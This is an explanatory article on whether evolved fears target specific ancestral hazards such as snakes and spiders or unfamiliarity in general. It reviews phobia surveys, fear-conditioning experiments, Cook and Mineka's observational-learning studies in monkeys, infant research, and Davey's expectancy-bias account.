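# Prepared fears: is evolved caution aimed at particular hazards or at the unknown in general?

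## Why some dangers are feared more than others

Fear is the state that moves an animal to avoid or escape danger. In humans, fears of snakes, spiders and heights are common, while fears of hammers, electrical outlets, knives and guns are rare. Yet Cook and Mineka (1989) pointed out in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* that a bad experience with a hammer or an outlet may be at least as likely as one with a snake. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about why some dangers are feared more than others. Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that natural selection left people ready to acquire certain fears. A *prepared fear* is one that a species learns unusually easily because its ancestors faced that danger. Other psychologists think that ordinary learning, guided by what people already expect, can produce the same pattern.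 A third possibility is that animals are wary of anything unfamiliar, and that snakes are less familiar than hammers.

### How common the fears are

A specific phobia is a persistent, intense fear of a particular object or situation, out of proportion to the real danger. About 8% of women and 3% of men have one in any twelve-month period, according to Barnhill's *Specific Phobias*, a page of the MSD Manual for doctors. In the largest international survey, of 124,902 adults, 7.4% had had a specific phobia at some time in their lives (Veale, Beeson and Papageorgiou, 2025, *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes*). Animals were the most common object, at 3.8%, ahead of blood, injuries and injections at 3.0%, high places at 2.8%, and still water or weather at 2.3%. *Girls' Stuff?* (2022), a paper on mothers' stereotypes and their daughters' fears, gives an estimate of 2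 to 3% for snake phobia, and *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy* (2024) cites 3.5% for spider phobia.

Surveys give far larger numbers when they count self-described phobias or questionnaire scores instead of diagnoses. In a Greek national poll reported in thebest.gr's *Έρευνα aboutpeople* (2026), 81.7% of respondents said they had some phobia. Fear of heights was the most common, at 34.1%, against 10% for flying and 9.4% for needles. *Snake phobia among the general population of Tamil Nadu, India* (2024) reports that 52.2% of 2,032 people scored above the cut-off on a twelve-question snake questionnaire. Fear of snakes is not universal, though. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* (2025) reports that, of 786 people who rated their fear of snakes from 1 to 10, about a third answered below 3 and another third above 7.

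The contrast between snakes and hammers is also less clear than it sounds. The international survey left out the miscellaneous category of phobias, which would have included a phobia of hammers, so it cannot show how rare such phobias are. Clinics also see a different mix of phobias. Veale and colleagues searched the records of a large London mental health service for 2011 to 2015 and found 1,017 patients with a specific phobia. Among the adults, 161 had a phobia of vomiting, 112 of flying, 93 of needles, 80 of spiders, 72 of confined spaces and 59 of heights. Snakes were not among the three most common animal phobias, which were of spiders, rodents and dogs. Part of the explanation must be that people seek treatment for fears that interfere with their lives, and Londoners rarely encounter snakes.

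Some people have phobias of flying and needles, which are recent inventions. A defender of the evolutionary account can redescribe these as fears of older dangers, treating flying as height plus confinement and a needle as a wound. That may well be right, but if every modern phobia can be redescribed this way, no list of phobias could count against the account.

Several research teams had raters score patients' phobias from 1, for objects unlikely ever to have been dangerous to people, to 5, for objects that were probably dangerous before modern technology. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) reports that most phobias scored 4 or 5 in London (69 cases), Sri Lanka (88) and Scotland (49), though a Dutch group using a different rating method reached somewhat different conclusions. The raters were judging a past that nobody observed, and it is easy to think of a reason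 why almost anything was once dangerous. Cross-cultural rankings partly avoid this problem. *Animals evoking fear in the Cradle of Humankind* (2023) reports that Somalis ranked snakes, scorpions and large carnivores as the most frightening local animals, which is close to the Western pattern except that spiders frightened them less. They also ranked lizards high, which the researchers attributed to local beliefs that lizards are dangerous.

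### How a fear is learned in the laboratory

Psychologists study how fears arise by creating small ones through *fear conditioning*, a method descended from Ivan Pavlov's work on learned reflexes. In *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022), Ney, Luck and colleagues pooled experiments from their laboratory that used nearly the same design, one typical of the field.

A volunteer sits in front of a screen with two electrodes on the palm of one hand and a shock electrode on the other forearm. The experimenter raises the strength of the shock in steps until the volunteer calls it unpleasant but not painful. Two pictures, such as a circle and a square, then appear four times each without a shock, so that the novelty wears off. In the learning phase, each picture appears eight more times, for six seconds at a time. Without telling the volunteer the rule, the experimenter ends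 every showing of the circle, but none of the square, with a shock.

The shock is the *unconditioned stimulus*, the unpleasant event that provokes a response without training. The circle is the *conditioned stimulus*, a cue that comes to provoke a response after being paired with the shock. The square is there for comparison. Shocks make people jumpy in general, so only a difference between their responses to the two pictures is evidence of learning about the circle. Afterwards both pictures appear eight times without a shock. The learned fear then fades, which is called *extinction*.

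Ney and colleagues' first analysis covered 594 people, half of whom saw shapes and half neutral faces. The two pictures drew equal responses in the first two showings of the learning phase, but from the next pair of showings onward, the picture that came with a shock drew a larger response. Data from the extinction phase, when the pictures were shown without shock, came from 402 of these people. The difference in response was largest in the first two showings of that phase and less than half as large after that, though a small difference remained at the end. Sixty-five of the 594 could not say afterwards which picture had come with the shock.

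Ney and colleagues measured the *skin conductance response*, a small change in how well the skin conducts electricity when a person sweats. They looked for a response that began one to four seconds after the picture appeared. Psychologists use this response as a measure of arousal because it is cheap to record and hard to fake. But Cook and Mineka doubted that it always indicates fear, because people also sweat slightly when something merely catches their attention. Ethics also limit experiments on human volunteers to mild, short-lived fears, so it is hard to generalize from the laboratory to real phobias.

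Avoidance resembles what a phobia does to someone's life. Cook and Mineka put an object in an open box, with a food treat at the far side. A calm monkey reached over the object within two or three seconds, while a frightened one left the food alone for the whole one-minute test.

The third kind of evidence is what people report. Ney and colleagues gave volunteers a slider that ran from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant". In *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026), Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues recorded 119 people's skin responses to pictures, then asked them to rate their fear of the pictures from 1 to 7. Higher ratings went with a greater chance of a skin response, so the two measures partly agree. Ratings can still differ from behaviour. In *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* (2024), car crashes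 and electricity drew unexpectedly strong ratings of fear, yet very few people avoid wall sockets. Whether people fear one thing more than another can therefore depend on how fear is measured.

### The assumption that any cue will do

Ney and colleagues found nearly the same result for shapes and neutral faces on their main measure. For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists of learning would have expected this, because they assumed that the nature of the cue hardly mattered. This assumption is known as the *equipotentiality principle*. The learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956, in a passage reprinted in a Macmillan textbook, that animals could attach almost any response "to any stimulus that the organism can perceive". The assumption was convenient because, if learning follows the same laws everywhere, psychologists can discover them with rats pressing levers or pigeons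 pecking keys and apply them to other animals and people.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes in detail how John Garcia came to doubt this through radiation research. Garcia's group was looking for biological effects of low doses and found few, except that rats drank less in the radiation chamber. The rats drank from plastic bottles there and from glass ones in their home cages, so perhaps the plastic gave the water a taste that they had linked to feeling ill.

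In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats water sweetened with saccharin from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats sick with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. Later they tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided the sweet water much more than the bright, noisy water, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

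The experiment is persuasive because the cue that rats avoided more depended on the punishment. If the sweet taste had simply been more noticeable, rats should have avoided it more in both groups. If sickness had simply been the stronger punishment, it should have produced more avoidance of both cues. The result is a *selective association*, a pairing that an animal learns more easily than others for reasons other than one cue being more noticeable. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His group repeated the study with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues, and the rats again linked taste to sickness and the visible feature to shock.

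Domjan points out that the original study had no control groups, so it couldn't rule out another explanation. A shock might make a rat warier of all lights and noises for a while, and sickness might make it warier of all tastes, without the rat learning to link the two particular events. In 1981, Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects occur but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise right after a shock but not five minutes later. Sickness similarly made them avoid an unfamiliar taste, but this effect was gone after six hours.

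Miller and Domjan then ran a version whose results the temporary wariness could not explain. Each trained rat was exposed once to either a light or a taste, followed by either a shock or an injection that made it sick. The next day it received the other punishment, so all trained rats had experienced both, and those given the same cue differed only in which punishment had followed it. Several days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had been followed by shock or a taste that had been followed by sickness. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

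Another objection was that adult rats may have learned that tastes predict illness from a lifetime of stomach upsets after meals. So Domjan's group tested one-day-old rat pups. Because the pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, the group used a smooth cardboard floor in place of light and noise. The pups already linked taste to sickness and the feel of the floor to shock, so experience after birth is an unlikely source of the bias.

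This was enough to refute equipotentiality as a general law, but it shows less about fear of snakes than textbooks sometimes suggest. The rats tended to associate pain with things outside the body and sickness with things they had swallowed. These are very broad kinds of cue, and the bias did not concern any particular predator or poison. An animal could be born with it and still have to learn from experience which creatures are dangerous.

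### Three explanations and their predictions

The narrowest of the three accounts is that evolution built in expectations about particular dangers. Ohman and Mineka describe a "fear module", a fast and automatic brain system centred on the amygdala, which responds most readily to cues that went with deadly encounters in the mammalian past. Snakes and heights are *ancestral threats*, while guns are a *modern threat*, too recent for evolution to have shaped a response. On this account, people can still learn to fear an arbitrary cue, but they learn the fear less easily or lose it sooner. This caution is *hazard-specific*, meaning that cues marking a known kind of danger set it off.

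Another view is that one general learning system handles all cues, and that people learn some fears more readily because of what they already expect. Volunteers have heard stories about snakes and watched other people recoil from them, so a shock after a picture of a snake fits their beliefs in a way that a shock after a picture of a flower does not. Cook and Mineka, who favour preparedness, concede that experiments on humans cannot rule this out, because researchers cannot control what volunteers have seen and heard beforehand.

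*General caution* is avoidance triggered by unfamiliarity or uncertainty, whatever the object. Rats are reluctant to consume new flavours (*neophobia*), and Domjan found that rats that had recently been sick were even more reluctant. Such caution doesn't require a stored list of hazards. It can benefit an animal if avoiding something harmless usually does little harm compared with failing to avoid something deadly.

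The accounts make different predictions for someone who meets each of the following for the first time:

| Explanation | Old hazard (a snake) | New hazard (a bare live wire) | New harmless object (an odd-shaped toy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow evolved fears | Fear after little or no bad experience, and slow to fade | Little fear at first; a bad experience teaches it slowly, or the lesson fades soon | No fear, and hard to instil |
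| General learning guided by expectation | Fear in proportion to what the person has experienced or heard | The same rule: strong fear once the person expects harm | No fear, unless it resembles something that the person thinks harmful |
| General caution toward the unfamiliar | Wariness that fades with harmless contact | Wariness before any injury | The same wariness, which fades with harmless contact |

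A hammer or a wall socket is new to the species but familiar to its owner, and general caution depends on the owner's familiarity. On the third account, socket phobias are missing because people have handled sockets without harm since childhood. This account has more difficulty explaining fear of dogs. Few animals are more familiar, yet dogs were the object of 40 of the 252 animal phobias among the London adults. Familiarity may calm most people but not someone whom a dog has bitten, and in that case learning explains part of the fear.

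One animal can have several of these systems at once. Rats have at least two, since they avoid new flavours in general and also link flavours to sickness in particular. The first two explanations are harder to tell apart. An adult who quickly learns to fear a picture of a snake could have an inherited readiness to do so, or could have spent decades hearing that snakes are dangerous. The skin response would look the same in both cases, so separating the explanations requires a learner that has never encountered or heard of a snake.

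## The case for narrow fears built by evolution

Martin Seligman's theory began with a dinner in 1966. He ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, then one of his favourite foods, and about six hours later he started to vomit. The sauce tasted foul to him from then on. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled five ways in which this did not fit what he knew about conditioning. Six hours had passed between the sauce and the sickness, far longer than laboratory learning allowed. He had turned against the sauce but not against the steak or the white plates. The aversion was still there thirteen years later, although ordinary conditioned responses fade easily. It persisted even after he learned that a stomach flu was going around, so the sauce was probably not the cause. The aversion also made evolutionary sense, because food is more likely than a plate to cause sickness.

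In a 1970 review that built on Garcia's work on taste and sickness in rats, Seligman proposed that evolution has left each species *prepared* to associate some events, *unprepared* for others, and *contraprepared* for still others, which it learns to associate with great difficulty or not at all. In these terms, a rat is prepared to connect a taste with sickness and contraprepared to connect a light with it. He also suggested, more boldly, that the laws of learning themselves change along this scale, with different mechanisms in the brain and in thought at each end.

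A year later, Seligman applied the idea to phobias in *Phobias and Preparedness* (2016, a reprint of the 1971 paper), contrasting them with the fears that psychologists create in the laboratory. Phobias cluster on a limited set of objects, contrary to the equipotentiality principle. They often begin after one bad experience and are hard to extinguish, and reasoning does little to change them. Seligman took these as the marks of prepared learning, which he considered selective, fast, slow to fade and probably "noncognitive".

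Any strong fear could have three of these marks. Someone who fears snakes avoids them, and so misses the harmless encounters that would extinguish the fear. Seligman himself noted that avoidance learning, unlike simple fear conditioning, does not fade quickly in the laboratory. A person who nearly drowned may stay afraid of water while knowing that the local pool is safe. Selectivity is different, because a general learning system has no obvious reason to fear snakes more readily than hammers unless experience has supplied one.

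Selectivity is also the part of the theory that lasted. According to Ohman and Mineka, learning researchers soon criticised the claim that the laws of learning vary, and the field has given it no serious attention since the 1970s. Evidence from many species and several types of learning, however, supports the existence of selective associations. Seligman's review had more than 300 citations by 1980, but he considered it a failure because researchers had mostly kept looking for similarities. He had hoped they would compare associations across species and habitats.

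### The fear module

In 2001 Ohman and Mineka rebuilt the theory around a *module*, meaning a fairly independent system of brain and behaviour that does one job. They argued that early mammals faced predators that struck fast and without warning, so a mammal that identified the danger a moment sooner was more likely to survive. They gave a separate evolutionary argument for each of the fear module's four properties.

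The first property is *selectivity*, the readiness to respond to ancestral threats. A short list of triggers saves time because a threat can be recognised after very little processing. The fears need not be inborn, though. Ohman and Mineka thought that a snake might frighten an animal only if it was already distressed or had learned to associate snakes with something bad.

They also explained why evolution might favour quick learning over a fear that is present from birth. Learning by trial and error is dangerous, since most animals would die before they learned which predators to avoid. But predators differ from place to place and change over time, and some specialise in one kind of prey. An animal that fled from all of them would needlessly give up good feeding grounds. If it can learn a fear from one or two experiences, it gets most of the safety and gives up less feeding ground.

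The second property is *automaticity*. The response starts whether or not the person wants it to, and perhaps before they are aware of having seen anything. Ohman and Mineka argue that speed mattered and that the system arose in animals with simple brains, which could not deliberate. They concede that long practice can also make a skill automatic, so automaticity alone is weak evidence of an evolved system.

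*Encapsulation* means that once the fear response is under way, conscious thought has little power to stop it. Ohman and Mineka reasoned that the system is older than language and conscious thought, and that a time-tested reaction was safer than a new plan when a predator was close. They allowed that fear could still influence thought. A frightened person may come to expect bad outcomes more than the evidence warrants, which would keep that person trying to escape.

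The fourth property is a *dedicated circuit*. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, receives signals from the cortex and the thalamus (a relay for the senses) and passes them to areas that control freezing, flight and bodily arousal. Mammals appear to share this circuit, which lies beneath the cortex. Ohman and Mineka inferred that it is ancient and that its age explains why deliberate thought has so little control over it.

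Ohman and Mineka compared the case for the module to a medical diagnosis, in which no single sign is enough but several together can be convincing. Three of the signs, automaticity, encapsulation and the amygdala circuit, do not bear on the dispute because they describe fear once something has triggered it. A general learning system could produce the same fast, stubborn response in a person who had learned to fear guns. The narrow account therefore rests mainly on selectivity, and they acknowledged that most of the research had addressed that property.

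They set out what a researcher must show to establish a selective association. Let L(cue, outcome) stand for how well an animal learns to connect a cue with an outcome. For snakes and flowers, the requirements are:

1. L(snake, fear) > L(flower, fear)
2. L(flower, food) > 0
3. L(snake, food) ≤ L(flower, food)

The first is the difference that needs explaining. The second shows that flowers can work as a cue for something. The third rules out the possibility that snakes are simply more noticeable, as Garcia and Koelling's crossed results had done for tastes.

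### Monkeys that had never seen a snake

Rhesus monkeys reared in a laboratory have no experience of snakes, so Susan Mineka and her co-workers used them to test the theory. Mineka, Keir and Price (1980) compared ten monkeys reared in the wild with ten reared in a laboratory (PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* reprints their abstract). Each monkey had to reach past an object to get food, and the objects included a real snake, toy snakes and model snakes. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were considerably afraid of all of these, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

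Rhesus monkeys therefore do not seem to develop a full-blown fear of snakes without experience. The wild-reared ones had probably learned it, and learning it by being bitten would be dangerous. In experiments published in 1984 and 1985, Mineka, Cook and others tested whether monkeys can learn the fear from one another. Over several sessions, laboratory-reared monkeys that were not afraid of snakes watched a wild-reared monkey (the *model*) react to one with intense fear. Most of the observers quickly became very frightened of snakes and were still frightened three months later. The more fear the model displayed, the more the observer acquired.

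Mineka and Cook later studied how this learning works. All observers were distressed the first time they watched a frightened model, but in later sessions only those that could see the snake kept reacting. Mineka and Cook interpreted the model's alarm as an unconditioned stimulus that observers soon get used to, so the continuing reaction was probably the observers' own new fear of the snake. One session was enough for observers to acquire a significant fear.

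This explains how a fear of snakes could spread through a troop, but it does not show that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than other things. Perhaps a monkey would learn to fear anything that frightened its companions. To find out, the researchers needed a model monkey that was as terrified of something harmless, such as a flower, as it was of a snake, but monkeys are not terrified of flowers. If the model had been only mildly nervous around flowers, the observers would have learned less simply because the model showed less fear.

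Cook and Mineka solved the problem with videotape. They filmed two models reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. One model was a 32-year-old female born in the wild, and the other was a 7-year-old female that had learned her fear in an earlier experiment. Cook and Mineka then edited the film to replace the snake with a different object, so that the same models, making the same movements, seemed to be afraid of a smaller toy snake on one set of tapes and silk flowers on the other.

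The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys, aged 4 to 11, with no experience of snakes or flowers. One group watched the snake tapes and the other the flower tapes. Each tape had six one-minute scenes of fear, mixed with fourteen five-second scenes in which the model calmly reached over a wooden block for food. The monkeys watched two tapes per session for 12 sessions over three to four weeks, so each saw about 144 minutes of fear scenes.

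Before and after this, the monkeys took the reaching test, with toy snakes or silk flowers in the box. Cook and Mineka timed each reach and counted signs of distress from a list of twelve, such as clutching the cage, grimacing or retreating to the back wall.

Before the tapes, both groups reached for the food about as quickly over the new object as over a wooden block. Afterwards, the snake group took significantly longer to reach over the toy snakes and was significantly more distressed by them, while the flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before. The flowers were brighter than the rubber snakes, at least to human eyes, and the snakes did not move, so neither colour nor motion can explain why the monkeys learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers.

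A second experiment, with 20 other laboratory-reared monkeys, replaced the snakes and flowers with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The rabbit matters because, unlike the flowers, it is an animal. This time each tape showed both toys. For one group, the models seemed terrified of the crocodile and calm near the rabbit, and for the other group it was the reverse. Cook and Mineka repeated the reaching test after sessions 4, 8 and 12. The first group became afraid of the crocodile but not of the rabbit. The second group became afraid of neither, and its slight distress at the rabbit declined.

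Showing both toys on every tape also guarded against a subtler explanation, which Domjan had raised about Garcia's rats. If the panic had merely made the monkeys wary of crocodiles, the rabbit group should also have come to fear the crocodile, because it saw the same panic and the same crocodile.

Cook and Mineka had also run an experiment that addressed the second and third requirements. They used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals for a food reward, and the monkeys learned at fairly similar rates with both. So the monkeys could see the flowers and learn about them, even though they did not learn to fear them.

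### What the monkeys leave open

These experiments are the best evidence for an inherited bias in learning about danger. An animal that learned about everything in the same way, and had no prior information about snakes or flowers, should learn to fear both equally well from identical displays of fear. General caution about unfamiliar things does not explain the result either, because all the toys were unfamiliar and the monkeys reached over them without hesitation before they watched the tapes. Weeks of practice with blocks may, however, have made them bolder than wild monkeys. The conclusion still has several limits.

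The two experiments had 22 and 20 observer monkeys, each split into two groups, so there were only about ten monkeys in a group. That is enough to detect a strong fear of snakes, but less good for showing that monkeys cannot learn to fear flowers, because a weak effect might not reach significance in so few animals. Cook and Mineka were aware of this, and it was one reason they ran the first experiment. In an earlier version, which had snakes and flowers on the same tapes, few monkeys showed any fear of the flowers, but they worried that those tapes were too confusing. The simpler tapes gave the same result.

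Cook and Mineka could not check how closely the monkeys watched, because the television blocked their view of the cage. If the monkeys watched the flower tapes less closely, that could explain some of the difference. The reward experiment makes this less likely, though learning to work for food is a different task from watching another monkey panic. Cook and Mineka also reported no reward experiment for the crocodile and the rabbit, so only the comparison of snakes and flowers meets all the requirements.

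Another worry is that the models in the films were really looking at snakes, so their reactions may have included movements that suit a snake, such as where they stared or how far away they kept. Those movements might make less sense when the film showed flowers instead. Cook and Mineka noted that crocodiles provoke a similar kind of fear, but this only partly answers the worry for the toy crocodile and toy rabbit, since the rabbit had the same disadvantage as the flowers.

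It is also unclear why the monkeys could learn to fear the toy snake and crocodile. In surveys, people report more fear of animals they consider ugly, slimy, fast or abrupt in their movements. Cook and Mineka thought these qualities were unlikely to explain their results, because rubber toys are neither slimy nor fast and the monkeys had never met the live animals. They also considered whether animals seem frightening when they look very different from one's own kind. This would fit the difference between the crocodile and the furry rabbit, since the laboratory monkeys had lived among furry companions. But people fear rats, which look much like rabbits, and rarely fear ladybirds, which look hardly more human than cockroaches. Cook and Mineka did not claim to have shown that monkeys inherit a stored picture of a snake.

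The evolutionary part of the argument is indirect as well. India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has plenty of venomous snakes, but Cook and Mineka found few data on how often snakes killed monkeys and even fewer for crocodiles. They proposed two tests. One was to repeat the experiment with primates that evolved without dangerous snakes and so should lack the bias. The other was to use a turtle, a reptile that never threatened monkeys.

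The largest gap is that the experiments included no modern hazard, such as a live wire, so they didn't test the narrow account's prediction about such hazards. All four kinds of object were evolutionarily old, so the results can't show whether the monkeys were biased toward ancestral threats or toward some broader quality that reptiles happen to have.

### Human infants and the difference between noticing and fearing

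Very young children are the nearest human equivalent of a laboratory-reared monkey. Bownds (2008), in *innate fear of snakes in young humans*, summarised an experiment in which children aged three to five looked for a target picture on a touch screen, such as one flower among eight snakes. They attended more to snakes than to flowers, frogs or caterpillars, and this was equally true whether or not they had seen snakes or pictures of them before. Caterpillars are a useful comparison because they have a similar shape.

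Other researchers have found that infants as young as five months quickly detect ancestral threats. But attention is an ambiguous measure, so Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, measured six-month-olds' pupils, which widen when the body is aroused. The infants saw pictures of spiders, flowers, snakes and fish for five seconds each. The researchers matched the colours of each spider to a flower and each snake to a fish, and equalised the pictures' size and brightness, because pupils also respond to light. Parents wore opaque glasses so that they could not react to the pictures.

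In the first study, each of 16 infants saw pictures of spiders, flowers, snakes and fish. Their pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres for spiders, 0.03 for flowers, and 0.16 for both snakes and fish. Hoehl and colleagues thought that the infants might be reacting to living creatures in general, or that arousal from the snakes had carried over to the fish. In a second study, 16 infants saw only snakes and 16 others saw only fish. The averages were 0.29 millimetres for snakes and 0.17 for fish, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

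Hoehl and colleagues concluded that humans have an evolved mechanism that is sensitive to both spiders and snakes. The spider result is fairly clear, although the study compared spiders with a plant, so infants may have been responding more to animals in general than to spiders. The snake result is shakier than the summary suggests. If arousal from snakes had spilled over to the fish in the first study, the response to fish should have dropped when infants saw fish alone. It stayed almost the same, while the response to the same snake pictures nearly doubled. The fish may somehow have dampened the response to the snakes, or the two small groups of infants may have happened to differ.

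Even a solid result would not show what the infants felt. The developmental psychologist Vanessa LoBue and others have argued in response to studies like these that infants can notice something without fearing it. Pupils widen with interest as well as alarm, and one study that Hoehl and colleagues cite found that seven-month-olds had wider pupils when looking at happy faces than at fearful ones.

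Fear has more specific signs. Ohman and Mineka list a faster heartbeat and a stronger startle reflex, the blink that follows a sudden noise, among the best of them. In an experiment reviewed by Hoehl and colleagues, infants of six to nine months watched films of moving snakes and elephants while hearing a happy or a frightened voice. Their hearts beat more slowly when snakes were paired with the frightened voice than with the happy one, and they startled less while watching snakes than while watching elephants. A slower heartbeat usually goes with paying attention. Neither result looks like fear, though Hoehl and colleagues found the startle result hard to interpret, and the films differed in brightness and colour.

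Preparedness requires only that infants, like the laboratory monkeys, learn to fear snakes easily, not that they already fear them. The evidence that infants learn this fear easily is thin. Researchers testing whether infants connect snakes and spiders with frightened faces or voices found the connection only in girls in one study, and only for moving snakes in another. In a third study, nine-month-olds looked longer at spiders, but not at flowers, when they saw them with a fearful face. They looked longer at snakes than at fish regardless of the facial expression.

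A middle position is that evolution may have given humans only a tendency to look at snakes, and that people learn the fear itself in the ordinary way. A toddler who stares at a snake has more chance to notice adults backing away from it. Fear of snakes would then be common without any special link between snakes and fear. The monkey experiments are some evidence against this. If snakes merely attracted more attention, they should also have been a better signal for food than flowers, but Cook and Mineka found that the two worked about equally well.

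The anthropologist Lynne Isbell argues in her *snake detection theory* that the need to spot snakes quickly shaped the evolution of primate vision. Etting, Isbell and Grote (2014), in *Factors increasing snake detection and perceived threat in captive rhesus macaques*, point out that the danger from cats and birds of prey grows as they approach because they can cross long distances fast, which snakes cannot do. A monkey that has seen a snake can usually stay out of its reach, so most of the benefit comes from seeing it in time.

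Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023) review the evidence for this theory in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*. Adults find snakes in crowded pictures faster than they find other animals, even in poor viewing conditions, and the brain's early visual response is larger for snakes than for spiders. Researchers still dispute how well such tasks represent the conditions in which primates met real snakes. The theory is also compatible with several accounts of fear, since an animal that is very good at spotting snakes might still have to learn from experience that they are dangerous.

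### How narrow the categories are

Evolution explains a fear of spiders less easily than a fear of snakes. Landová and colleagues note that few species of spider have ever been a serious danger to people. Some researchers think people avoid spiders out of disgust, as possible carriers of disease. Another suggestion is that people's ancestors needed to fear scorpions, which are related to spiders and more dangerous, and that the fear spread to spiders. If so, the two animals should belong to one category, and someone very afraid of spiders should also react strongly to scorpions.

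Landová and colleagues tested this by asking adults to find a target in a picture and press a button, while an irrelevant animal in the middle of the screen competed for their attention. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of spiders responded more slowly when the animal was a spider, and somewhat more slowly when it was a crab. Their scores made no significant difference with scorpions or snakes. Response time increased with fear significantly more steeply for spiders than for scorpions, so the contrast between the two doesn't rest only on the lack of a significant effect for scorpions. But the animals made no difference to how soon people's eyes first reached the target, so the result depends on the slower measure, the button press.

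People's fear ratings for the pictures also fell into four separate groups, one for each kind of animal. Participants who were very afraid of spiders rated snakes as slightly less frightening than other participants did. Snakes and scorpions were the most distracting animals for people with little fear of spiders, which Landová and colleagues took as a sign that scorpions are an ancestral threat in their own right.

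Oddly, crabs slowed down the participants who feared spiders, even though participants did not rate crabs as very frightening. Landová and colleagues suspect that these participants briefly mistook the crabs for spiders. This agrees with Ohman and Mineka's idea that the fear module relies on a quick, crude check of simple features, such as a wavy line for a snake or many legs around a body for a spider. They argued that such a check should err toward false alarms. Such a category is narrow in that it leaves out scorpions, but it includes a harmless animal with a spider-like outline.

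The evolved fear may cover reptiles more broadly than snakes. Mineka's wild-reared monkeys feared lizards and the toy crocodile as well as snakes, and Ohman has proposed that mammals have a general readiness to fear reptiles, dating from when dinosaurs hunted them. Cook and Mineka could not tell whether the monkeys had inherited a fear of lizard-like animals or had learned to fear snakes and extended that fear to things that resembled them.

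The same ambiguity affects the study of spiders and scorpions. Learned fears also spread to things that look alike, so a person once frightened by a spider might well flinch at a crab and ignore a scorpion. Landová and colleagues tested adults who already had their fears, so their results are better evidence of where such fears stop than of where they came from. To find the limits of an inherited category, someone would have to teach inexperienced monkeys to fear spiders, as Cook and Mineka did with snakes, and then show them a scorpion.

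## The case for general learning guided by expectation

Unlike laboratory-reared monkeys, the adults who volunteer for fear-conditioning experiments already have opinions about snakes. In *Preparedness and phobias* (1995), Graham Davey, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, agreed that people connect snakes and spiders with unpleasant events more readily than they do flowers. But he argued that such opinions explain much of what other psychologists had credited to evolution.

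Davey's account starts from the claim that people have an *expectancy bias*, meaning that they expect something bad to follow certain cues before anything bad has happened. He and his co-workers tested this with mock conditioning sessions in which no shock ever came. People still expected shocks after pictures of threats, both modern and ancestral.

Davey then argued that the expectation creates and sustains the learned fear. A volunteer who already half believes that a shock will follow the snake needs few pairings to become convinced, and may go on expecting the shock after it has stopped coming. Julian Wiemer, who reviewed this research in a doctoral dissertation at Würzburg, notes that telling people which cue goes with the shock can make them respond to that cue, so expectation can produce a conditioned response without any pairings.

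On this account, how strongly people expect harm depends on how dangerous they judge the cue to be, how much it resembles the unpleasant event, and how afraid of it they already are. In *The expectancy bias model of selective associations*, Davey and Dixon (1996) found that ratings of all three predicted how much people expected a shock, for both ancestral and modern threats. A 1989 experiment by Alfons Hamm and colleagues illustrates the role of resemblance. People first rated how well various pictures and unpleasant events went together, and they rated an angry face with a loud scream highest. Volunteers then learned to respond to an angry face that signalled a scream, but learned little when a landscape signalled it.

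Finally, Davey held that personal history and culture influence these judgments. The Somalis who ranked lizards among the most frightening animals, apparently because of local beliefs, may be an example. People can also expect harms other than pain. Davey, Cavanagh and Lamb later drew on the idea that people also fear animals as sources of disease, and Wiemer cites experiments in which people afraid of spiders expected a nauseating drink after seeing pictures of spiders.

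Davey thought that inherited predispositions might exist alongside expectancy, but that expectancy could explain several findings that predispositions could not.

### Seeing a link that is not there

If expectation shapes learning, people should sometimes learn a connection that doesn't exist. Andrew Tomarken, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook tested for this in 1989. They recruited people with high or low fear of snakes or spiders and showed them pictures of the animals, along with mushrooms and flowers. Each picture was followed by a shock to the left arm, a tone, or nothing. Each outcome followed each kind of picture a third of the time, so the pictures did not predict the shocks. The researchers told the volunteers beforehand to watch for any relationship, and afterwards asked them what percentage of each kind of picture had come with a shock.

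According to Wiemer, the fearful volunteers estimated that a shock had followed about 50% of the snake or spider pictures. Their estimates for the other combinations were around 30%, close to the truth. The volunteers with little fear estimated about 40% for snakes and spiders. Psychologists call this overestimate an *illusory correlation* or *covariation bias*. In a second experiment, a striking but harmless chime with a flashing light produced no such overestimate, so people were not just remembering any noticeable event that followed a snake.

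Mineka counted these results as support for evolved selective associations, but Davey's account explains them too. In 1993, Richard McNally and Todd Heatherton asked people to imagine taking part in such an experiment. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the estimates of people who had actually taken part, so the bias could have existed before the experiment began. In 1990, Peter de Jong and colleagues created such a bias with a neutral picture. They paired it with the unpleasant event disproportionately often at the start of a session, then evened out the numbers over the rest of it. The volunteers still overestimated the connection. A general learning system that gives weight to early evidence would behave this way, whatever the picture showed.

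Later experiments, which measured expectations and final estimates in the same people, gave mixed results. Fearful and unafraid volunteers often both began by expecting shocks after the threatening pictures, but only the fearful ones still overestimated the shocks at the end. Davey and Dixon found a larger initial bias in the fearful group, which could explain the difference in final estimates. Two other research teams found no difference in initial expectations, so something else must have kept their fearful volunteers from learning the true rate.

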